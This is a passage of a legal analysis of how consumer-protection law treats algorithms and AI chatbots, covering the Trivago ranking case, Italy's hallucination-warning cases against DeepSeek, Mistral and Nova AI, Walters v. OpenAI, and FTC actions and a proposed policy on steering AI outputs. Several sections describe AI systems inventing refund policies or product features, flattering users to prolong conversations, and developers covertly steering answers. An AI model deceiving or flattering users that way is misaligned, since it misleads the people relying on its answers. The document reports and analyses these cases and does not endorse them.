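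The experts disagreed about how much the bids mattered. Bajanov trained a machine-learning model to predict which offer would win. Bids had a relative importance of 53% to 59% in its predictions, and room prices 1% or less. Parkes changed the inputs to Trivago's algorithm and measured the effect, which gave 46% to 60% for price and 34% to 45% for bids. He compared the problem to apartments in his neighbourhood, where natural light seems to decide which one people choose if the rents are all about the same, but only because nobody visits an overpriced apartment.

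The judge did not choose between the two methods, because the experts had used them to answer different questions. Even on Parkes's figures, the bid was "a very significant factor". Both experts also agreed that when a more expensive offer ranked above the cheapest one, the difference in bids explained the result better than anything else. ACCC chair Rod Sims went further than the court in the press release *Trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates*, saying the rankings were "based primarily" on what booking sites would pay.

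Trivago also argued that a high bid was a sign of a good offer, because a site will pay more for a click that is likely to become a booking. Parkes searched the website in 2019 and compared 85 pairs of offers. Where amenities such as free cancellation differed significantly, the difference favoured the top offer. The judge was not persuaded. Neither expert knew how booking sites set their bids, and Parkes had not valued the amenities or looked at the offers that Trivago had excluded.

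The judge heard the two experts in closed court because parts of the algorithm were commercially sensitive, and he tried to keep confidential details out of his published reasons. The public judgment omits the minimum bid, for example. But Trivago also weakened its defence by leaving part of the algorithm unexplained. It said its score took account of the quality of each booking site's web page, but it called no employee to explain how it measured that quality, and neither expert could check. The judge refused to assume that the measure worked as Trivago described.

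On appeal, Trivago objected that Bajanov's predictive model relied on the algorithm's results rather than its code. The Federal Court of Australia saw no good reason why a court could not infer how an algorithm worked from its results. It also held that the ACCC did not have to prove bids were the main reason for choosing the top offer. It was enough that in many cases the offer was neither the cheapest nor better in some other way.

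### Intent, consumer loss and the penalty

Section 18 carries no fine, so the penalty was for breaches of section 29, which covers false statements about price, and section 34, which covers conduct liable to mislead the public about a service. The ACCC did not have to prove intent under either section, but intent can affect the size of the penalty. The Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (2022) lists relevant factors, including how deliberate the breach was, whether senior managers were responsible, and how much harm it caused.

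The judge found that Trivago had designed its website and algorithm intentionally, "in the sense of not accidental". The ACCC also wanted findings about the company's state of mind. He considered this unnecessary, doubted that the evidence was sufficient, and could not decide whether senior management had been involved. The penalty therefore did not rest on a finding that anyone at Trivago knew the site was misleading. Proof of such knowledge might have brought the penalty closer to the ACCC's request of at least A$90 million.

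Consumers clicked about 57 million times on top offers that were not the cheapest, which was 54% of all clicks on top offers. Trivago did not know which of these clicks led to bookings, so the parties used the data it did have to estimate that consumers had paid A$36,985,090 more than the cheapest offers would have cost. The judge reduced this to about A$30 million to allow for cancellations. Where Trivago could track bookings, about 3% of clicks led to one, which suggests an average overpayment of a little more than A$20 per booking. Hardly anyone would sue over that amount, so without a regulator Trivago would probably have kept the benefit.

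The penalty went to the government, not to consumers, and the judge saw no evidence that Trivago had compensated anyone. He estimated that the company had gained at least A$53 million in extra revenue. Trivago argued that this meant only about A$1.7 million in profit, but the judge noted that the company had spent roughly three-quarters of its revenue on advertising, which brought more people to the website. Trivago proposed a penalty of no more than A$15 million, which he thought would look like "an acceptable cost of doing business".

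A company whose chatbot invented a refund policy would have a better argument than Trivago that its conduct was not deliberate, because it chose to launch the chatbot but did not design the false answer as Trivago had designed its ranking. That argument would weaken if the company ignored complaints. The possible penalties are much larger now. For most of the period in *Trivago*, the maximum was A$1.1 million per breach, and it rose to effectively A$10 million in September 2018. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Australian consumer law reforms in tech* (2024), it has been at least A$50 million since 2022. The judge counted Trivago's breaches in the millions, so the theoretical maximum had little practical meaning, and he focused on what would deter Trivago and other companies.

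### Proving what a chatbot told its users

Trivago conveyed much the same message to everyone who saw a green offer, so the experts only had to check how often it was false. A chatbot's message varies with the user's wording, the earlier conversation and chance, so a regulator has to establish what the chatbot told people before checking whether it was true.

It is fairly easy to show that a single chatbot answer was false. A customer with a screenshot can compare it with the company's actual policy, and nobody has to explain how the model works. The appeal judges in *Trivago* also rejected any requirement to show that a significant number of people were likely to be misled. Explaining how the model works matters more when the chatbot makes a claim about its own reasoning. If a shopping assistant recommends a hotel as the best match for a customer while its operator collects commission, a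 court may need to know how much the commission influenced the choice, just as the court in *Trivago* needed to know how much bids influenced the rankings.

The Trivago case is less helpful on whether a company is responsible for words that its software invented, because people at Trivago chose the layout that misled consumers. In *Google Inc v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2013), the High Court of Australia held that Google had not itself made the misleading claims in advertisements on its search pages, since the advertisers had written them. A company that deploys a chatbot would struggle to rely on that decision, because no outside advertiser wrote the chatbot's answer.

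The ACCC would need wider evidence to show that false answers were common, which would affect the penalty. The best source would usually be the company's logs. Suppose an airline's chatbot has had a million conversations about refunds, and an expert checks a random sample of 2,000 against the policies in force at the time. If 30 of them (1.5%) contain a false statement, the rate across all the conversations is probably between 1% and 2%, so the chatbot has misinformed customers in roughly 10,000 to 20,000 conversations. This random sample would be stronger evidence than the sample in *Trivago*, which came from three dates in the first 17 months of a period of nearly three years.

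The ACCC can require a company to hand over information, and it used this power to get Trivago's click and session figures before it sued. A judge could protect customers' private conversations with the same kind of closed hearing that protected Trivago's algorithm. A company that has deleted its logs, or never kept any, is a harder problem. The court in *Trivago* was willing to use estimates where data was missing, but those estimates came from the company's own records.

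Without logs, an expert could put the same question to the chatbot many times, starting a new conversation each time and varying the wording as real customers would. This works well for frequent errors but, like testing before release, can miss rare ones. The company may also have replaced the model since the customer used it, so the expert would need the old version, with its original instructions and documents. Parkes's searches had a similar limitation, since he made them more than a year after the dates in the main data. Even with the old version of the chatbot, the tests would not show how many customers asked that question.

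### The Treasury review

In October 2024, the Australian government announced a review of whether its consumer law could deal with AI. The Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* (2025) concluded that the law, together with other legislation, is "broadly capable of adapting effectively" to AI products and services, though some provisions could be clearer. Clayton Utz's *Fitness for purpose in a different sense* explains that the Treasury saw no need to rewrite the law or add a chapter on AI, because the ban on misleading conduct already covers AI systems. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *AI and the Australian Consumer Law*, the report recognised that opaque and autonomous systems may increase the risks to consumers.

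On liability, *Trivago* supports the Treasury's conclusion, since the court applied a general rule to an algorithm without needing a special one. The case is less reassuring about proof, because the ACCC had a stable web page and a company with detailed commercial records, whereas section 18 does not require a deployer to keep its chatbot's conversations.

So far, the government has mostly monitored the issue. According to the Australian Treasury's *Review of AI and the Australian Consumer Law* page, consumer affairs ministers agreed to continue monitoring the law, and the findings are for federal, state and territory governments to consider. In October 2025, a minister promised further reviews as AI agents develop and mentioned plans to ban unfair trading practices (Australian Treasury, 2025). In December, the ACCC's *Recent developments in artificial intelligence* (2025) listed misleading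 conduct, fake reviews, manipulative design and scams among the consumer risks of AI.

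## Italy's hallucination cases against DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI

Trivago explained its rankings too vaguely to correct the impression that its website gave. In 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority, the Autorità Garante della Concorrenza e del Mercato (AGCM), similarly alleged that the providers of three chatbots had not told users clearly enough that the chatbots hallucinate. The suspected unfair practice was the lack of a clear warning, so the AGCM's case did not depend on any particular false answer.

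All three companies promised to add warnings. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks* (2026), a press release of 30 April, announced that the authority had closed the cases because of these commitments. The closing dates below are the dates of the authority's decisions.

| Case | Service and provider | Opened | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|
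| PS12942 | DeepSeek, from two Chinese companies of that name | 2 April 2025 | 16 December 2025 |
| PS12968 | Le Chat, from Mistral AI of France | 3 June 2025 | 17 February 2026 |
| PS12973 | Nova AI, from ScaleUp of Turkey | 30 May 2025 | 21 April 2026 |

### What the services told users

DeepSeek's chat window carried the disclaimer "AI-generated, for reference only", in English even when the conversation was in Italian. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025), a resolution by Italy's communications regulator, quotes AGCM's opening notice at length. AGCM considered the disclaimer too generic to tell an average consumer that an answer might be invented. DeepSeek's terms of use stated that outputs could contain errors and made users alone responsible for acting on them. But the terms were only in English, and users had to scroll to the bottom of the home page to find the link.

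Le Chat had no warning in its chat window or on its sign-up page. According to the notice quoted in AGCOM's *Delibera n. 307/25/CONS* (2025), Mistral's help centre mentioned incorrect answers, but desktop users had to go through four screens to reach the text, which seemed to exist only in English and French.

Nova AI sells access to other companies' models, including ones from OpenAI and Google. AGCM found no warning about hallucinations anywhere in the service, even in its terms, although the companies behind those models warned their own users. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 80/26/CONS* (2026) quotes a second complaint, that Nova did not make clear which models a subscriber would get or why they were worth paying for. That complaint is an ordinary one about describing a product accurately, and it would have arisen even if the models never made a mistake.

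### Why choosing a free chatbot is a commercial decision

AGCM relied on articles 20 to 22 of the Italian Consumer Code, which put the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive into national law. Article 20 contains the general ban on unfair practices, article 21 covers misleading actions, and article 22 covers misleading omissions. A practice breaches them only if it is likely to affect a consumer's commercial decision, and opening a free chatbot does not seem to be one in the ordinary sense.

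AGCM reasoned that using DeepSeek means choosing it over its competitors, which is a commercial decision. In the Nova case, it added that this holds even when the user pays nothing. Without a proper warning, users would make that choice in the mistaken belief that the answers were fully reliable. They might then rely on those answers in making further decisions about their health, money or legal position.

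It is reasonable to treat the choice as commercial, since companies compete for users of free services and hope to profit from them later. It is less clear that a warning would change the choice, because every large language model hallucinates and a user who learned this about DeepSeek would have had little reason to switch to a competitor. The argument about later decisions is stronger, because a user who had read a clear warning might have checked an answer about a medicine before buying the medicine. However, some of those later decisions are not commercial, and AGCM did not explain how the law would treat them.

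Mistral argued that everyone already knows that AI systems hallucinate, and pointed out that Le Chat's answers generally advised users to check them where necessary. It also argued that Italian consumer law did not apply before 29 May 2025, when it began promoting Le Chat in Italy with the telecoms company Iliad (AGCM, 2026). Mistral said its lack of Italian terms showed that it had not been trying to win Italian customers. This argument was awkward because its app was already available in Italian app stores and conversed easily in Italian. The authority accepted Mistral's commitments without ruling on the defences.

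DeepSeek's defence resembled that of the chatbot company in Hangzhou. DeepSeek told AGCM (2025) that no provider had managed to eliminate hallucinations, and that it reduced them by training on varied data and using retrieval-augmented generation. The Hangzhou court took such measures as evidence of reasonable care, but AGCM's complaint concerned what users knew about the remaining errors, which these measures did not address.

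### What the companies promised

PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, compares the three sets of commitments. The notices in the table are translations from Italian.

| | DeepSeek | Le Chat | Nova AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent notice in the chat | "Always check the accuracy of the answers, which may contain inaccuracies" | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers" | AI answers may not be accurate, and users should check them |
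| Before sign-up | The same warning above the registration button | Chat notice visible before log-in; links to the terms on the sign-up page | The same warning on the sign-up page |
| Translation into Italian | Terms of use | Terms of service and the entire website | Warning and terms of service |
| Other promises | Extra notice on medical, legal and financial answers; work to reduce hallucinations | Fuller explanation of errors in the terms | Clearer description of the models and subscriptions |
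| Time to implement | 90 days | Four months for the website; the rest was in place by December 2025 | 60 days |
| Deadline for reporting to AGCM | 120 days | 120 days | 90 days |

AGCM expected DeepSeek's new notice to work better than the old one because it was in Italian, used the word "always" and mentioned inaccuracies directly. It also considered the text's colour and size. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Generative AI and “hallucinations”* (2026) takes the Mistral decision to mean that a company must warn users when and where the risk arises. This is clearly better than a link at the bottom of a home page, but AGCM's decisions on DeepSeek and Mistral cite no tests of whether users notice such a warning or act on it.

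Only DeepSeek promised to make its answers more accurate. It agreed to remove low-quality training data, train its models further on specialised questions and answers, and give them access to authoritative sources when they generate answers. AGCM welcomed this as an experiment in the self-correction of AI models, but considered the warnings alone sufficient to meet its concerns. The promise sets no target, and PPC Land points out that DeepSeek must report that it has taken the measures but need not show a measurable fall in errors. AGCM would therefore find it hard to prove that DeepSeek had broken this promise, though it could easily check whether a warning banner was displayed.

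Under article 27(7) of the Consumer Code, AGCM can close a case without finding an infringement by accepting commitments that then bind the company. If the company breaks them, AGCM can fine it between €10,000 and €10 million and, for repeated breaches, suspend its business for up to 30 days. AGCM can also reopen the case if the facts change or the company supplied misleading information.

This gave Italian users warnings much sooner than litigation would have, but no court or regulator has decided whether DeepSeek, Mistral or ScaleUp broke the law by failing to warn them. The DeepSeek decision does not directly bind other providers, as the advertising lawyers' network GALA notes, but it shows them what AGCM is likely to accept. A user who lost money because of a false answer would have to prove the unfair practice without an earlier finding to rely on.

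There is little public evidence about compliance. In its April press release, AGCM said the companies had added permanent notices below their chat windows. The deadlines for implementing and reporting on the commitments should all have passed by autumn 2026, but the companies write the reports themselves and send them to AGCM.

### The dispute with the communications regulator

Because the practices took place online, AGCM had to ask the communications regulator, AGCOM, for an opinion in each case. AGCOM refused to give one all three times. It argued that the matter fell under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries and is enforced in Italy partly by AGCOM. In its view, a chatbot that gathers information from the web and combines it into one answer works as a search engine, and it cited a recital of the EU's AI Act that mentions chatbots that search the web as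 an example.

AGCM replied that searching is only one of a chatbot's functions, and often an optional one. Its staff typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and DeepSeek. Google returned results about a song by Dalida, while DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how they were. AGCM also argued that calling a service a search engine does not make it an intermediary. The Act covers services that transmit, temporarily store or host information, and AGCOM had not shown that a chatbot does any of these. The recital states only that AI systems *may* be provided as intermediary services.

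AGCM's best argument was that it could enforce consumer protection law whether or not the Digital Services Act applied. The Act leaves that law in place, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2018 that sector-specific rules displace the law on unfair practices only where the two are incompatible. A duty to warn users in Italian does not obviously conflict with the Act. AGCM went ahead, but AGCOM reserved the right to act on its own, so the two regulators still disagree.

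The classification could matter more in a case about a false answer. The Digital Services Act partly protects intermediaries from liability for information that others supply, and a chatbot provider might try to claim that protection. The Munich court's ruling on Google's AI Overviews weighs against such a claim, because the court treated the generated summaries as Google's own statements.

### Walters v. OpenAI

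Warnings have already helped OpenAI defeat a lawsuit. In May 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

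The judge gave three independent reasons for her ruling. The first concerned the meaning of the output. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Georgia law requires a statement that a reader could reasonably understand as describing "actual facts" about the claimant. The judge held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the output that way. Second, Walters had failed to show that OpenAI was at fault. Third, he admitted that he had suffered no actual damage.

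The warnings mattered most to the first reason. OpenAI told the court that a line directly below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". Users saw another warning when they logged in, and the terms of use told them to verify text before publishing it. But Riehl also had unusual reasons to doubt the answer. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and knew that its training data ended before the lawsuit began. Riehl found out within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The case is therefore weak evidence that a warning alone would protect a company against someone who believed the answer.

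According to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters cited OpenAI's warnings as evidence against it, arguing that it was hard to imagine a defendant showing "more awareness that it was circulating false information". By this argument, a company that knows its model sometimes errs is at fault for every error. The judge rejected it, reasoning that it would impose strict liability and make it impossible to operate a language model, however much care the developer took. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and he had not challenged OpenAI's expert, who described the company's efforts to prevent errors as industry-leading.

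Commentators disagree about how far the ruling should extend. AEI (2025), a Washington think tank, considers it sound policy because it encourages developers to warn users repeatedly and to work on reducing errors. Goldman observes that defamation suits over hallucinations have no future if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will keep giving disclaimers so much weight as people come to trust AI and stop checking it. Her doubt seems justified, because a court can hardly hold that a reasonable user would disbelieve a chatbot once most users believe what it tells them.

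The person harmed by defamation is also in a different position. ChatGPT gave its answer to Riehl, so Walters could not check it first, even if he knew about ChatGPT's warnings. The users AGCM wanted to protect can at least read the notice and check the answer.

### What a general warning can excuse

In consumer law, a warning matters if it changes what an ordinary consumer understands. A company cannot contract out of section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law, but a prominent notice may prevent its conduct from being misleading. English law also limits a business's power to exclude liability to consumers, because unfair terms do not bind them. DeepSeek's clause making users alone responsible for the consequences would face similar scrutiny under EU rules on unfair contract terms. AGCM quoted the clause but did not challenge it under those rules.

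A general warning should carry the most weight when the provider has no special knowledge of the subject, as when a user asks Le Chat about a medieval battle and can reasonably expect to check the answer elsewhere. It should carry much less when an airline's chatbot describes the airline's own refund policy, because a passenger told to "check the answers" would naturally ask the airline, and he thought he was already doing that by using the chatbot. A warning below Air Canada's chat window would have given it a better argument against Moffatt, but probably not a winning one, since the tribunal saw no reason why he should check one part of the airline's website against another.

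The notice's effect also depends on the rest of the service. Users may miss or discount a small grey line when the answer is fluent or advertising promises reliability. The Munich court did not accept Google's argument about what users know about AI, whereas the Georgia court accepted a similar argument about one experienced user who had checked the answer.

### Whether users act on warnings

Experiments suggest that warnings can make people more cautious without always improving their decisions. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson gave 400 people difficult logic questions and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures. The participants answered first on their own and then again after seeing advice from a language model. The researchers varied how they presented the advice, for example by adding a disclaimer. These changes reduced reliance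 on wrong advice but generally did not make people better at judging when to rely on the model.

One would expect this from a notice that never changes. It appears below both correct and incorrect answers, so it doesn't help the reader tell them apart.

A warning in the answer itself may work better. In *I'm Not Sure, But...* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the system used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. They still accepted some of its mistakes. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

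DeepSeek's extra notice on medical, legal and financial answers falls between the two designs. It appears inside the answer, but it depends on the topic and not on how likely the answer is to be wrong. Neither experiment tested the Italian notices or the effect of seeing the same line hundreds of times, which probably makes people notice it less.

### Shifting the risk to users

Critics can fairly object that a general warning does not make answers more accurate and may just shift the burden of errors from the company to its users. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers and 2% of them are wrong. If a notice persuades one user in ten to check, and checking always works, it catches 2,000 of the 20,000 errors. Halving the error rate would prevent 10,000 without any effort by users. Users who followed DeepSeek's instruction to "always" check would also have to verify the 980,000 correct answers,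 which would remove much of the reason for using a chatbot. The company could also cite the notice against anyone who did not check.

DeepSeek replies that no provider can promise zero errors. AGCM agreed that current technology cannot eliminate hallucinations, and the Georgia court refused to make OpenAI liable for every one of them. If errors are unavoidable, users are better off knowing about them, and a regulator that demanded perfect accuracy would in effect ban the product.

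The reply is correct, but a regulator can require more than a warning without requiring perfection. AGCM could have required DeepSeek to measure how often its models wrongly answered a fixed set of Italian medical, legal and financial questions, before and after the promised improvements, and to publish both error rates. That would have given users a reason to choose one chatbot over another, the commercial decision AGCM had set out to protect.

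## The US Federal Trade Commission's move from AI advertising to AI outputs

While Italy's competition authority objected to what three companies had failed to tell users about their chatbots, the FTC's first AI cases concerned advertising claims. It treated AI tools like any other advertised product and asked whether the seller could support its claims. In July 2026 it proposed a more ambitious policy, under which the way a developer trains its model could count as deceiving users, even if the developer had made no specific promise about the training.

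### DoNotPay and Workado

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It told customers that they could sue for assault without a lawyer and produce valid legal documents almost instantly. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the service's work was as good as a human lawyer's, and had not hired lawyers to check it. The company had also offered to check a small business's website for hundreds of possible legal violations using only the customer's email address, but the FTC alleged that this feature did not work.

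The lack of testing was enough for the FTC's case, because an objective claim implies that the company making it has some basis for it. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 and agreed to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not claim that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

Workado sold a tool that estimated whether a person or an AI system had written a text. It advertised the tool as 98% accurate and trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model was suited only to academic writing, and that independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general text. A coin toss would be right about 50% of the time.

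Workado paid nothing under its order, which became final in August 2025. The order requires the company to have reliable evidence for any claim about the tool's accuracy, to email customers about the settlement, and to report to the FTC on its compliance. The main threat is the penalty for breaking such an order, which could be up to $53,088 per violation.

These cases are legally conventional. Sayyed (2026), who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, considers in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* that the traditional deception test applies "without modification" when a company makes a specific claim about its AI without support. But both companies signed consent orders, which are binding settlements, so no court tested the FTC's evidence. The theory also requires a false advertisement, so the FTC could not have used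 it if DoNotPay had described its service modestly and then produced the same poor documents.

### Rytr and the means of deception

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant that had many uses, including drafting customer reviews. A user could type a few words and receive a review full of details the user had not supplied. In one of the FTC's examples, a request about dog shampoo produced a review by a supposed dog owner whose pet now shed less and had a shinier coat. Some subscribers generated tens of thousands of reviews.

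Rytr did not post these reviews, so the FTC could not easily allege that Rytr itself had deceived shoppers. The FTC relied instead on "means and instrumentalities" liability, under which a company breaks the law by supplying someone else with the means to deceive. The classic case is *FTC v Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a manufacturer labelled underwear as wool when much of it was cotton. The shops that bought it understood the trade's labels, but their customers did not. The Supreme Court still upheld the FTC's order against the manufacturer.

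The FTC also alleged that offering the review tool was an unfair practice. The settlement, announced in September 2024, banned Rytr from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, but required no payment. The Commission approved it by three votes to two.

Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented. Ferguson argued that the tool had lawful uses, since an honest customer could use it to draft an accurate review, and that the mere possibility of fraud did not make it illegal. Holyoak objected that the FTC had not shown the substantial injury that an unfairness claim requires and had ignored the tool's benefits. The FTC had not identified a false review that a subscriber had published.

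The comparison with *Winsted* supports the dissenters, because the underwear label was false when it left the factory, whereas a draft review becomes deceptive only if someone publishes it without having had the experience it describes. But the number of reviews supports the other side. Nobody can honestly review ten thousand purchases, and Rytr could presumably see how much each account was producing. A narrower case, based on accounts Rytr kept serving after they passed some implausible number of reviews, would have answered much of Ferguson's objection. It would also have resembled the argument for treating a company as reckless when it keeps running an AI agent after learning that the agent lies.

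The FTC, by then chaired by Ferguson, set the order aside in December 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, the government had told the agency to review past orders that might burden AI innovation. The Commission, now with only two members, concluded that the original complaint had not met the requirements of the FTC Act and that the order unduly burdened the industry. Christopher Mufarrige, the head of consumer protection, said it was wrong to condemn a technology merely because someone could misuse it.

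The reversal suggests that, under its current leadership, the FTC is unlikely to pursue the developer of a general writing tool over how customers use its output. The reversal does not protect people who publish fake reviews, which a separate FTC rule has banned since October 2024.

### The proposed policy on steering

President Trump prompted the FTC's next step in December 2025 when he signed Executive Order 14365, part of an effort to limit state regulation of AI. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. According to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026), the order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its federal ban on deception preempts, or overrides, state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.

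The FTC missed the deadline by almost four months. On 1 July 2026, after a 2–0 vote, it invited comments on a proposed policy statement about the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems (FTC, 2026).

The FTC's argument begins with how companies advertise AI systems as tools for solving problems, using slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket". The FTC infers that these companies promise, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output possible with the available technology and resources. Users come to expect this and, according to a figure the FTC cites, accept answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. A company that secretly directs its model towards some other goal therefore breaks the promise. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the conclusion that companies which steer outputs "toward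 unexpected objectives" are likely to deceive users unless they adequately disclose the steering.

IAPP's *Consumers deserve the truth about AI systems* quotes the FTC's acknowledgement that users may expect a chatbot to balance accuracy with clarity and brevity, or may ask for something deliberately untrue, such as entertainment. The problem arises when the chatbot's answers serve a goal other than accuracy that the user has no reason to suspect. The FTC's main example is a developer that trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions to correct what it regards as "historical injustices".

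Under the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company can avoid the problem by making clear to users that it is putting other objectives ahead of those they requested or would expect. A clause in the terms of service is not enough. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC takes aim at AI accuracy* (2026) explains that the notice must be more prominent and persistent the more it conflicts with what users would otherwise believe. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) adds that a single notice may fail if later marketing obscures it.

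The table shows how the proposal would treat different kinds of output.

| What happens | The FTC's proposed view |
|---|---|
| A model invents a fact because of technical limits | No deception on that ground alone |
| A company misstates how often its model invents facts | May be deceptive |
| A company secretly trains a model to favour an ideological goal over the user's | Likely to be deceptive |
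| A company does the same but discloses it prominently | May avoid deception |
| A company secretly alters outputs to comply with state law | May still be deceptive |
| A model refuses to produce legally unprotected content, or withholds material for cybersecurity reasons | Exempt |

The Federal Register published the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on 7 July as a proposal without an effective date, and comments closed on 31 July. There is no clear evidence that the FTC has adopted a final version. Even a final statement would only tell companies how the FTC reads existing law, and the agency would still have to prove each case. In *Ctrl Alt Deceive*, BCLP nevertheless expects the statement to matter to almost any company whose AI tool generates output for users.

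### Why hallucinations fall outside the proposal

The FTC sets its most important limit in a footnote. Its position covers design decisions that steer a model, but hallucinations caused by the technology's limitations do not "in and of themselves" raise a concern under section 5 of the FTC Act. This seems odd, because the ordinary deception test does not require intent, and the FTC repeats in the same document that a company's motive is irrelevant. A user who relies on an invented court case is equally misled whether or not the developer intended it.

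The FTC is applying the test to the company's promise about the model. Moriarty distinguishes statements *about* AI models from statements *by* them. If a developer promises only that its model aims at accuracy, and trains it for accuracy, an occasional invented court case does not make the promise false, but a secret instruction to omit certain cases does. The developer's purpose matters because the supposed promise is about a purpose, but its reasons for having that purpose do not matter.

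This leaves some uncertainty about unintended falsehoods that result from a goal the developer chose. Suppose a developer trains a shopping assistant to maximise sales, and the assistant starts to invent product features, as El and Zou's models sometimes did. The developer didn't plan the false claims but did choose the sales objective, which a shopper who asked for the most suitable watch case would not expect. The FTC could argue that the undisclosed objective was the deception, without proving that anyone intended a lie. The same reasoning might apply to a chatbot that flatters its users because its developer rewarded long conversations. This would be the proposal's most useful application to unintended deception, but the FTC's examples are about ideology.

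The footnote should not protect an airline whose chatbot invents a refund policy, though the airline's lawyers would probably quote it. The proposal concerns companies that market AI systems, while the airline has made a false statement about its own terms. The FTC's 1983 policy on deception also has no exception for honest mistakes.

The proposal also requires less of developers than Italy's competition authority did, because a company that says little about hallucinations faces less legal risk than one that understates them.

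### Who decides what is accurate

In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), the advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Their first, technical objection is that a language model has no unaltered, neutral version against which the FTC could measure a distortion. A model fresh from its initial training is not much use for answering questions, so developers train it further, and every such step involves a choice about which answers are better.

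The groups accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for some systems, such as one that diagnoses disease from images with known answers, and that a single fact in a chatbot's answer can be right or wrong. But they reject the idea that a language model's behaviour as a whole, like a search engine's ranking, can be accurate.

Their main legal objection is that the First Amendment's free speech protection forbids the government to act as an arbiter of truth. They compare the policy to an agency deciding that a newspaper had put ideology ahead of accuracy, then requiring it to change its editing or carry a prominent disclaimer. They also note that the FTC's examples of distortion, such as the pursuit of "equity", all come from one side of American politics. A later Commission could use the same power against models whose answers on climate science or vaccines it disliked.

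The FTC's best reply is that it would be regulating advertising, not answers. The First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial claims, and the proposal would let a developer give its model any political slant as long as the developer does not lead customers to expect otherwise. The FTC made a similar distinction in *Rodale Press* (1967), when it challenged advertisements promising that a health encyclopaedia had answers to any health problem, while saying that it was not challenging the statements inside the book.

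Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, a technology policy think tank's submission, doubt that the separation works here. They argue that nobody can enforce a promise of objectivity without judging whether the content is objective. In 2004 the FTC's chair, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" for this reason. *Rodale* was an easier case because whether readers can prevent most diseases by following a book is a question of fact.

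Szóka and colleagues are right about contested subjects, but their objection is much weaker where the hidden goal is measurable. They accept that an AI system's product advice may be deceptive if it depends on a concealed financial interest. *Trivago* shows how a court could handle such a case, since the judge found that payments had affected the ranking without needing to define the ideal hotel. Sayyed similarly recommends limiting the FTC's policy to questions that evidence can settle, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named or avoided data the company had promised not to use.

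The FTC has shown some interest in going further. The Cato Institute's *Public Comment* notes that in February 2026 the agency warned Apple News that its selection of stories might deceive users. That warning makes the newspaper comparison less far-fetched.

Moriarty points out that Ferguson himself had earlier dissented when the FTC referred a complaint about Snapchat's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department, saying that the complaint conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public. Several states have since accused Snap of advertising My AI as safe for young people although it gave them advice about hiding alcohol and drugs. If the FTC's complaint was similar, it involved a more specific claim than the implied promise of neutrality that the agency now wants to rely on.

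### What AI companies have promised

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research centre, argues that the FTC has not identified a promise that companies broke. OpenAI says that accuracy "will never reach 100%". Anthropic warns in its consumer terms that answers may contain material errors even when they look accurate, and tells users to check them independently. The terms for xAI's Grok contain similar warnings. ICLE concludes that the FTC may have no viable case under its own theory, because deception normally requires a specific and important misrepresentation.

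These warnings tell users that a model may fail to reach the right answer, but not that its developer has directed it towards a different one. Similarly, a doctor who admits that she can be wrong has not disclosed that a drug company pays her. Many of the warnings also appear in terms of service, where they would not carry much weight under either the 1983 policy or the new proposal.

ICLE also relies on competition, since users can compare chatbots and switch. It cites Google's quick revision of a chatbot after public criticism of the chatbot's ideologically charged false outputs. Competition may well correct errors that conspicuous, but it is less effective against subtle steering, which users cannot detect from a single answer and may mistake for an honest view of the evidence.

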